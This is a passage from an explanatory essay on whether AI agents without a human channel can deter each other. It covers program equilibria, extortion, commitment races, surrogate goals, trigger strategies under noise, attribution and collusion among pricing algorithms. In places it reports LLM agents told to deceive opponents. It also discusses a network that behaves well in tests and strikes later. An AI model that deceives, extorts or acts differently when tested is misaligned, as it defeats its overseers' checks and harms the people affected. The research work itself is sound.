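A program can avoid the problem by simulating its opponent instead of proving things about it. It runs the other program, then makes the same move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must sometimes hold fire without simulating, say 5 percent of the time. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, in a program that holds fire, and every program above it copies that move. Two of these programs always hold fire against each other, and an opponent that always strikes faces a strike 95 percent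 of the time, well above the threshold of 1/3. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome possible in program games generally unless they share a source of random numbers.

### Seeing only part of the code

Rivals would rarely show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that are given only the probability of facing each possible opponent. Such a program holds fire if the opponents it would hold fire against have a high enough combined probability. With a "caution" setting of 0.8, for example, that combined probability must be at least 80 percent.

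They worked out how eight simple programs behave against each other, then varied transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They computed the equilibria at each level of transparency and also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14, or 0.07 with signals based on the programs' text. With a caution of 1, no level below full transparency was enough.

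A system that controls dangerous weapons would presumably need a high caution setting, and therefore an almost complete view of its opponent. The exact thresholds mean little outside the model, which assumes that each side knows its opponent is one of eight listed programs. They also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

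### Language models that read and write strategies

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. Twelve models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when random strings replaced every name in the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

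To see whether this would be good enough for deterrence, let p be the share of planned strikes that a reader detects, and r the share of peaceful programs that it mistakes for attackers. If the reader strikes whenever it predicts a strike, then striking is worth 3(1 − p) and holding fire is worth 2 − 3r. Deterrence requires

p − r > 1/3.

A reader that correctly identifies each kind of program 84 percent of the time has p = 0.84 and r = 0.16, which is easily enough. But it would attack a peaceful opponent about one time in six, and an opponent could make p much lower by writing its code to mislead the reader.

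The models in this test are now old, and current ones would probably do better. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only whether a program would attack without provocation, not how it would respond to an attack.

In another experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both sides. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, the model playing each side saw the code its opponent had used in the previous match. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

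The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved toward variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Although they had full access to the code, they came to rely on punishing what the opponent had already done, which is possible only when the game continues after the first strike.

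The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents on average. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated longer competition, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

### Extortion

A program that punishes attacks can just as easily punish a refusal to give in to demands. Suppose A submits a program that holds fire 60 percent of the time and strikes the other 40 percent if B's program always holds fire against it. Otherwise, A's program always strikes.

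B averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 if it submits and gets at most 0 if it resists, so it does better to accept being struck 40 percent of the time. A then averages 2.4, more than it would get from peace. A can strike even more often, because B prefers submission as long as A holds fire more than a third of the time. A can therefore average almost 2.67 and leave B with almost nothing. If B's program also strikes any program other than A's, the pair is a program equilibrium.

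Extortion is one case of a general result. As *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes it, any feasible combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the strike game, each side can guarantee itself 0 by always striking. Equal peace and nearly complete submission by either side are therefore all equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one will occur.

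The outcome depends on which side commits to its program first. B can protect itself by submitting a program that strikes anyone who demands more than an equal share. If A reads this program before choosing its own, A no longer gains from extortion. But if A's program is already fixed, B only loses its 0.8 by resisting.

### A commitment race

In a commitment race, each side tries to commit first so that the other must adapt. The game of chicken is the clearest example, shown here with payoffs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use.

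| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Suppose A can submit either a locked program, which always dares, or a reader, which inspects B's code first. The reader swerves against a locked program, since 1 is better than −9, and two readers both swerve. If A thinks that B will submit a reader with probability q and a locked program otherwise, then A's options are worth:

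- locked: 5q − 9(1 − q) = 14q − 9
- reader: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Locking is better when q is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. At q = 0.9, it is worth 3.6, against 2.8 for reading.

B may reason in the same way. If both sides are 90 percent sure that the other will read and yield, both lock and both get −9. Open code does not help them, because neither program reads it. Better reading can make the problem worse, because the more reliably B's system reads and adapts, the safer it is for A to lock. And since a program that waits to read is the one that has to yield, each side has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other. Once both have committed, they have no human channel through which they might still agree to back down.

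*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a more ordinary case. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, and each prefers a different time. Each expects the other's program to give way to a fixed demand, so each submits a fixed demand, and the meeting never takes place. Both act rationally given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

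### Safe Pareto improvements

Both sides in chicken want to avoid the collision, but they may disagree about how the game would otherwise go. If each expects to win 5, no fixed division will satisfy both. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to resolve this disagreement. It changes the game so that, however the players would have played, no player ends up worse off and at least one may end up better off.

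Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this by adding a move to the game of chicken. B can concede everything, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose this on its own, because swerving is always better for it. But the two payoffs total 8, while those of the other peaceful outcomes total 6. The two sides then commit to a "token game." Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve," they reveal their choices together, and they carry out the outcome the table assigns to that pair of choices.

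| Tokens | Old payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) | What the sides actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: collision with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Neither side is worse off in any row, so both can accept the scheme without agreeing on who would have won. The scheme also doesn't encourage daring, because the threshold is still 5/6: locking is now worth 5q − 2(1 − q) and reading is worth 4q + 3(1 − q).

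The scheme requires the two sides to exchange tokens, make payments and bind themselves in advance. Machines could do this without people, but they would need a channel of their own, and something would have to enforce the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that an outside observer can check afterward whether the players kept such commitments. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could then enforce them, but neither is likely to restrain two military systems during a crisis.

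DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a version that works through the programs' code. Each program contains a default strategy and can also contain a renegotiation routine. If both programs have the routine, they compute the outcome of their default strategies. If that outcome is bad for both sides and the routines select the same improvement, the programs carry out the improvement instead. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side prefers to include the routine. Each also prefers to accept at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without making the other worse off.

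In chicken that payoff is 1, so two locked programs would get at least 1 each instead of −9. This may make daring more common, because a side that expects to get 1 from a collision gains nothing by swerving. Even if both sides always dared, they would be far better off than after a real collision. The result assumes, among other things, that the other side will not punish a program for being willing to renegotiate, but a hostile opponent might.

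In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld reported testing 350,000 random two-player games to see how often such improvements exist. Each player had between three and nine moves.

| Type of commitment | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Token game without payments | 9.0% |
| Token game with payments between the players | 46.3% |
| Giving the players' representatives different goals | 6.4% |

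Payments make improvements possible in many more cases, but in most of these only one player can gain. Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and payments make this bargaining harder. The percentages come from random games, which aren't a sample of real conflicts, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often the methods would work.

In chicken without the extra move, payments between the players achieve nothing, because every peaceful outcome already totals 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both tokens read "dare." In that case both players swerve and then pay 12 each, which leaves each at −9 as before, but the loss is in money instead of destruction. A buyer who expects each side to dare one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the contract, and the players share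 that whatever happens. The obvious difficulty is collecting the money from two armed systems.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are another way to try to make threats harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her the same amount, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

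The researchers tested this in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equivalent surrogate threat to burn money. A method succeeds if the model gives in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. They compared a prompt that explains the idea, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

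Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure came close, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking changed in a test for side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, nobody had made a threat but the model could still prevent money from burning, and ideally its behavior would not change. The three-step procedure changed the probability of acting by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the prompt by more than 10 when the model answered without reasoning first.

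The models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Newer models would probably follow the procedure more reliably. The experiment also tested only the target of the threat, so no threatener had to choose between hurting Bob and burning money.

If Alice suspects that the agent doesn't care about burned money, she will go back to the advertisements. She may also use the original threat out of indifference, since Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if Alice has not noticed the surrogate goal.

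### Is the code shown the code running?

The programs in these theorems are only a few lines long. Most modern AI systems are large neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove what such a network will do in every situation. Duclaux and colleagues say that connecting their small programs to such networks still has to be done. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's internal computations.

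Testing the network with thousands of simulated attacks instead may not reveal whether it will strike, because a network that can tell a test from a real attack could behave well in every test and still strike later. Suppose each side can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the side prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes of the program game are then exactly those of the ordinary game. In the strike game, both sides therefore strike, just as they would if neither had shown any code.

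Even a complete and readable program proves little if the opponent can load a different one or replace it after the inspection. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that two files are identical. But someone must still check which file the weapon has loaded, and the opponent owns the hardware that would report it. Human inspectors could check the hardware, but that would bring back something close to a human channel.

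Military owners also have a good reason to refuse to let the other side read their code. An adversary who can see when a system will retaliate may learn how to attack it without triggering retaliation. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's code exactly and are willing to take part in the program game, and leave weaker assumptions to future research.

It might be more realistic to let a short program decide whether to retaliate, even if a neural network does everything else. Language models can already write such programs. The opponent would then only have to verify the program and the sensors that feed it, and confirm that nothing else can fire the weapon or stop it from firing. If the owner won't allow even that, the opponent can judge the system only by its past actions.

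## Can punishment deter when moves are misread and answered at once?

An agent that sees only its opponent's actions can still deter that opponent if the two meet repeatedly. The simplest rule is the permanent trigger strategy, in which the agent holds back until it observes a violation and then attacks in every later round.

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side gets R if both hold back and P if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets T, and its victim gets S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. δ is lower if an agent is impatient or if the game may end before the next round.

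Against a permanent trigger, an agent that always holds back gets R / (1 − δ) in total. An agent that attacks gets T once and P from then on. Holding back is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for δ is one half. The threat deters at δ = 0.6, where holding back is worth 7.5 and attacking 6.5. The threat fails at δ = 0.4, where holding back is worth 5 and attacking about 5.7. The formula has the same form as the earlier deterrence condition, G / (G + L), where the gain G is T − R, the loss L is R − P, and δ replaces the probability of punishment.

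The punishment is credible even without a locked program, because once each side expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is each side's best reply. Both would still gain by calling the punishment off, and people who could talk might agree to do so. Agents without a channel cannot make that agreement, so the threat is more believable, but a punishment started by mistake is harder to stop.

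The result assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both sides know, nothing deters an attack in that round, so nothing deters one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Two systems that both expect to be retired on a known date would have this problem. The result also assumes that both sides give enough weight to future rounds. In a reinforcement-learning agent, a programmer sets this weight explicitly as the discount factor, but an opponent cannot read it from outside. The result also requires each side to see every move correctly, but real sensors make errors.

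### What errors do to retaliation

If each move has a 1 percent chance of being reversed, two systems using permanent triggers cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before an error sets off endless mutual attack. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a study of deep reinforcement learning with this kind of noise, describes the permanent trigger as highly sensitive to false signs of defection.

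Even tit-for-tat, which punishes an attack only once by copying the opponent's last move, can turn one mistake into a series of attacks. If both A and B use it and A attacks by mistake, B attacks in the next round, A retaliates in the round after that, and they keep alternating attacks until another error stops the cycle.

Let x be the chance that a move is cooperative, and ε the chance of an error. The copy of that move is cooperative with probability

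(1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x).

For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, the chance of cooperation, x, stays constant between rounds only at 1/2. Each copied move multiplies the distance from 1/2 by |1 − 2ε|, so x always approaches 1/2. The moves that A and B make in the same round belong to separate chains of copied moves, so they are independent. In the long run, each of the four outcomes therefore occurs a quarter of the time. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) gives a general method for calculating these shares by tabulating the chances of moving between outcomes and solving for the shares that stay constant.

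The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 instead of 3. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players would get the same average by tossing coins. A lower error rate only delays the decline, so *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise. The delay may be short for machines. At a thousand moves a second, an error rate of one in a million lowers the chance of cooperation from 100 to 75 percent in under six minutes.

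Errors also weaken the motive to retaliate. With a 1 percent error rate, an agent that never retaliates averages a payoff of about 2.96 against tit-for-tat, more than the 2.25 it would get by playing tit-for-tat itself. A learning agent could therefore learn to stop punishing, and its opponent could then learn to attack.

### Forgiveness and its price

Generous tit-for-tat ignores some attacks at random. If it ignores a third of them, two copies with a 1 percent error rate average 2.97 points per round. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows that two generous strategies like this return to mutual cooperation after an error, whereas two strategies that retaliate forever after one defection can get stuck in mutual defection.

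Forgiveness lowers the probability of punishment, so too much of it makes attacking worthwhile. An agent that attacks once and then returns to cooperating gains 2, but loses 3 in the next round if the opponent retaliates. If the opponent forgives with probability q and the agent is very patient, deterrence requires 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the limit drops to about 26 percent, because the punishment comes a round later and counts for less.

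An agent with many opponents may have to forgive less. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* studies agents whose experience in one relationship affects how they act in another. As this crosstalk increased, or as each agent had more neighbors, a group had to be less generous to resist a member that always defected.

Pavlov and contrite tit-for-tat are two other common repairs. Pavlov repeats its move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). If contrite tit-for-tat attacks by accident, it takes one round of punishment without striking back. The table compares the rules.

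| Rule | Average against a copy, 1% errors | Average for a constant attacker, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent trigger | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | About 2.98 | 1 |

Pavlov recovers from errors but does not deter at these payoffs, because a constant attacker alternates between 5 and 1 and so averages 3, the same as a cooperator. Contrition seems to both recover from errors and deter. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have.

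However, contrition depends on knowing who made the mistake. A machine can detect its own slips by comparing its commands with what it actually did. But if its opponent misreads an innocent move, the machine's records show no mistake, so it treats the opponent's punishment as an unprovoked attack and the feud starts anyway. Generosity works in both cases because it doesn't depend on knowing who was at fault.

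Agents also won't necessarily arrive at a forgiving rule. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated the evolution of very simple strategies for players who take turns and sometimes err. A forgiving strategy dominated one of the three stable outcomes, but the other two were constant defection and the permanent trigger.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

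So far each side has seen a definite move, whether correctly or not. Under imperfect monitoring, it sees only a noisy sign of what the other did. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members agree to limit output. No firm can see how much the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak.

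The firms choose a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. The trigger and the length of this price war can be set so that no firm gains by overproducing. Every price war then starts because of weak demand, and the firms know this. They still have to fight it, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce without being punished.

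In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each fall starts a ten-week price war. The firms therefore have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing each other, though none has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

A short calculation gives the cost of such false alarms in the prisoner's dilemma. Let an alarm sound with probability a when both sides hold back and b when one attacks, and let W be the value that each side loses when an alarm starts a round of punishment. Deterrence requires (b − a)W to be at least T − R. Innocent agents lose aW per round on average, so even the mildest punishment that works costs them

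(T − R) / (b/a − 1).

If a is 5 percent and b is 45 percent, W must be 5, and the loss is 0.25 per round. If a is 20 percent and b is 40 percent, the loss is 2 per round, which is all that the two sides gain from peace. With these payoffs, shared punishment is therefore useless unless an attack makes the alarm more than twice as likely.

Green and Porter list four conditions for their model: the industry is stable, firms choose only how much to produce, everything except each firm's own production is public, and the signal reflects conduct imperfectly. AI systems would easily meet the last condition. Stability is doubtful if their owners keep retraining them. The public information condition is even harder to meet, because two military systems would normally have separate sensors. If system A's sensor sounds an alarm and system B's does not, B will treat A's punishment as an attack.

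Green and Porter also think it natural to assume that the firms explicitly agree on the rule, given how complex it is. Agents without a signaling channel would have to arrive at the same trigger and punishment length some other way, such as by learning, which researchers have studied mostly in pricing algorithms.

### When faster replies weaken deterrence

If each side sees every move correctly, speed helps deterrence, because an attacker that faces a reply within a second has little time to gain from its attack. In the formula above, shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1.

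When monitoring is imperfect, a shorter round also gives each side less evidence about whether the other attacked. Suppose future payoffs lose 1 percent of their value per day and both sides watch one gauge, such as the total suspicious traffic on a shared network. An attack that lasts all day raises the day's average by one standard deviation. Once a reading passes a cutoff, both sides attack from then on. The table gives the average payoff under the best cutoff. A payoff of 3 means full peace, and 1 means constant conflict.

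| Time between moves | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| 70 days | 1.0 |
| 1 week | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 2.9 |
| 6 hours | 2.5 |
| 3 hours | 2.0 |
| 2 hours | 1.6 |
| 1 hour | 1.0 |

At 70 days, punishment comes too late to deter an attack. At one hour, an attack shifts the reading by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so a strict cutoff would almost never detect it, and a loose one would cause so many false alarms that peace would be worth no more than war.

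Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved a general version of this for two firms. Collusion becomes impossible as the time between moves shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, that the firms can react to it quickly, and that the signal depends only on their total output. As the interval shrinks, the gain from cheating falls in proportion, but the false-alarm rate needed to deter cheating falls no faster than roughly the square root of the interval, so false alarms eventually destroy everything the firms gain by colluding. The theorem holds even if the firms can treat each other unequally or pay each other compensation, because the signal does not reveal which firm cheated.

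The results differ when signals are sudden events that arrive at random moments. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) had already shown that faster moves can hurt cooperation in this case. Whether some cooperation survives in its model depends on whether the signal is bad news or good news.

A bad-news signal, such as an explosion, becomes more frequent when somebody violates the peace. Suppose explosions happen once in 200 days by accident and once in 5 days during an attack. An explosion is then 40 times as likely during an attack, whether the agents move every day or every second. False alarms therefore lower the payoff by about 0.05 per round at any speed, according to the formula above.

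A good-news signal is an event that becomes less frequent during a violation. One example is a successful inspection that happens about once a day on average while both sides hold back, and never during an attack. If the agents move once a day, the chance of seeing no inspection between moves is 37 percent in peacetime and 100 percent during an attack, so silence is some evidence of an attack. If they move every hour, the chance of silence is 96 percent in peacetime and 100 percent during an attack. The losses from punishing silence then exceed the benefits of peace, and cooperation fails.

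Fast machines would meet the condition about quick reactions. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the conflict. A missile launch is a sudden event, so quick retaliation can still deter it. A slow rise in network intrusions or border patrols looks more like continuous noise, and very fast agents may be unable to deter it by punishment alone. The third condition often fails between two opponents, since A's and B's missiles usually come from different places. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that collusion remains very limited if the signals about the two sides are highly correlated.

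Fast agents can't be relied on to ignore their hourly readings and decide once a day if they can still see the readings. An agent whose morning readings are reassuring can attack in the afternoon with less risk of punishment, and each side expects the other to reason this way. For daily decisions to work, the agents would have to be unable to see the data, or unable to act on it, until the day was over. The cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, found such an arrangement after its attempt to monitor a target price failed. A trade association collected each company's sales once a month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Two machines could use the same remedy only if somebody ran the reporting system or imposed the delay.

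The laboratory evidence comes from people. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had subjects play a repeated market game with noisy prices and varied how long the subjects had to wait before changing output. Being able to react quickly no longer helped the subjects collude once monitoring was imperfect.

### Attackers who hide behind each other

With more than two agents, a defender may detect an attack without knowing who made it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of which can attack at a time. The defender sees a noisy signal and works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty. It wants to punish the guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough that an attacker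 is guilty.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers who are more aggressive, or easier to detect and identify, are more attractive to imitate. North Korea already had a reputation for hacking when, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

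Better detection can make deterrence worse. In the paper's example, Iran is the defender and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce signal 1, which points to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, produce signal 1, or produce signal 2, which only Saudi attacks can produce. Iran retaliates against Israel after signal 1, because it is then 76 percent sure that Israel attacked, and against Saudi Arabia after signal 2.

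Now suppose Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce signal 2.

1. Signal 2 no longer proves Saudi guilt. At the old attack rates, it implies only a 38 percent chance that Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More Saudi attacks now produce signal 1, so Iran's confidence that signal 1 means Israel falls to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating after that signal too.
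4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran now detects every Israeli attack and deters none.

More certainty can also make an attack more likely when there is only one attacker. In another example, the defender sometimes finds code that proves guilt. An alarm without the code then looks more like a false alarm, so the defender retaliates less often after such an alarm, and the probability of attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Other improvements always help in the model, including fewer false alarms, better detection that leaves identification unchanged, and detecting more attacks whose source is clear.

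All of this assumes that attackers know how well the defender can identify them, and that the defender takes each attacker's past aggressiveness into account. A machine could do well at weighing past aggressiveness. Attackers are less likely to know how well they can be identified without a channel, although they could learn something from experience. The model also assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure who attacked, so it doesn't address the problem of making retaliation credible.

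A machine could instead follow a fixed rule that links each kind of technical evidence to a response, regardless of potential attackers' reputations. One attacker's aggression would then no longer make the machine less likely to retaliate against another. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender able to commit to the best such rule faces fewer attacks. In one example, this defender retaliates more often after strong evidence but stops retaliating after weak evidence, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of weak alarms are false.

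The defender in this model attacks only in retaliation, and its targets never strike back. Autonomous systems might attack first, and they might also strike back when retaliated against. For example, B might attack A, and A might wrongly retaliate against C. If C correctly identifies A as its attacker, the conflict can spread to C, which had no part in it. If C cannot tell who attacked it, it may do nothing, and Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could then prevent wider escalation.

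## Do pricing algorithms learn to deter each other?

Agents that cannot communicate could still deter each other if they learned from experience to punish attacks and to expect punishment. Researchers have looked for this mostly in pricing algorithms, which see each other's prices but exchange no messages. Two sellers keeping their prices high are much like two armed rivals keeping the peace, with high prices corresponding to restraint, even though they hurt customers. Each seller would gain by undercutting the other, so prices stay high only if each expects a response that would make undercutting unprofitable. That response is a price war, which also costs the punisher money.

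Most of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.22 per round. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93, and each would earn 0.34. If one seller cuts its price from that level to 1.66, it earns 0.41 in that round and leaves its rival with 0.20. A permanent return to competition would cost it more than 0.11 in every later round. That threat deters the cut if the discount factor is above about 0.4, according to the formula for trigger strategies. The agents in the best-known experiment had a discount factor of 0.95, so the threat was strong enough to deter a cut if they could learn to make it.

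### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two agents set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two agents could have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of what the agent would earn, now and later, by charging that price after those last-round prices. With 15 possible prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

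After each round, the agent updates only the cell it just used. In the main experiment, the new estimate is 85 percent of the old one plus 15 percent of a fresh one. The fresh estimate is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the highest estimate in the row the agent has reached. For example, if the old estimate was 6.0, the profit was 0.34 and the highest estimate in the new row is 6.2, the fresh estimate is 6.23 and the cell rises to about 6.03. The agents choose prices at random at first, but random choices become rarer until each agent almost always charges the price with the highest estimate in its row.

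The agents' behavior usually became stable only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. On average, their profits were then 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Most of this gain disappeared when the agents could not remember past prices or gave little weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.35, for example, profits were only 16 percent of the way to the monopoly level. Agents without memory cannot punish past price cuts, and the threat of punishment has little effect on agents that give little weight to the future, so both results fit the idea that punishment kept prices high.

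To test this more directly, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round and let the other respond. In pairs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other agent lowered its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and lowered the cutter's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average. After a small cut, both agents cut their prices further. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point, and concluded that the agents had learned to punish.

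### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market and then switched learning off. Prices averaged 0.668 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

The forced price cut had much the same effect as in 2020. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 946, or 92 percent. The algorithm that cut its price gained 0.035 in the first round on average and lost 0.208 afterward.

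But an agent can do better than cutting its price for one round and then returning to its old pricing. Once learning is off, the rival's table fully determines its response to every price, so a computer can work out the most profitable plan against it. That plan may involve undercutting the rival repeatedly, taking its next response into account each time. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's existing behavior, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could gain. The rival's reactions therefore deter simple price cuts, but they don't deter an agent that plans for them.

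This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that in about half of the 2020 sessions both agents were giving the best response to each other, with an average loss of only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check looked only for single-step improvements, after which the agent returned to its own table. The equations that Calvano and colleagues describe are linear, which fits this reading, because a search over whole plans would not be linear. Training might also explain some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, a small sample, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Running both checks on the same agents would settle the question.

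The other tests concern what kind of rule the agents had learned.

When the experimenters forced one agent up to the monopoly price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The rival's average price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51. The cuts are therefore not a response specifically to undercutting, as Epivent and Lambin had already found in the same market. They could still deter undercutting, because a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices also punishes undercutting.

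There were only 225 possible situations, so the researchers could follow each one to its end. In 914 pairs, all 225 led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices. Prices in these pairs would therefore return to normal after any cut, so their return is not evidence that the agents punish and then forgive. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92 percent of their sessions but described it as an ability to restart cooperation. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time, though they took about 14 rounds, compared with 5 for trained pairs.

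Each agent also played against a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 77 percent undercut this opponent within four rounds, so they had no general ability to recognize and avoid punishment. The test was hard because the agents could no longer learn and had probably never met such an opponent. An agent that failed it might still have learned to avoid punishment from its own partner.

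The researchers wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, into the same kind of table the agents used. Both rules worked, so the table format cannot explain why the agents had learned nothing similar.

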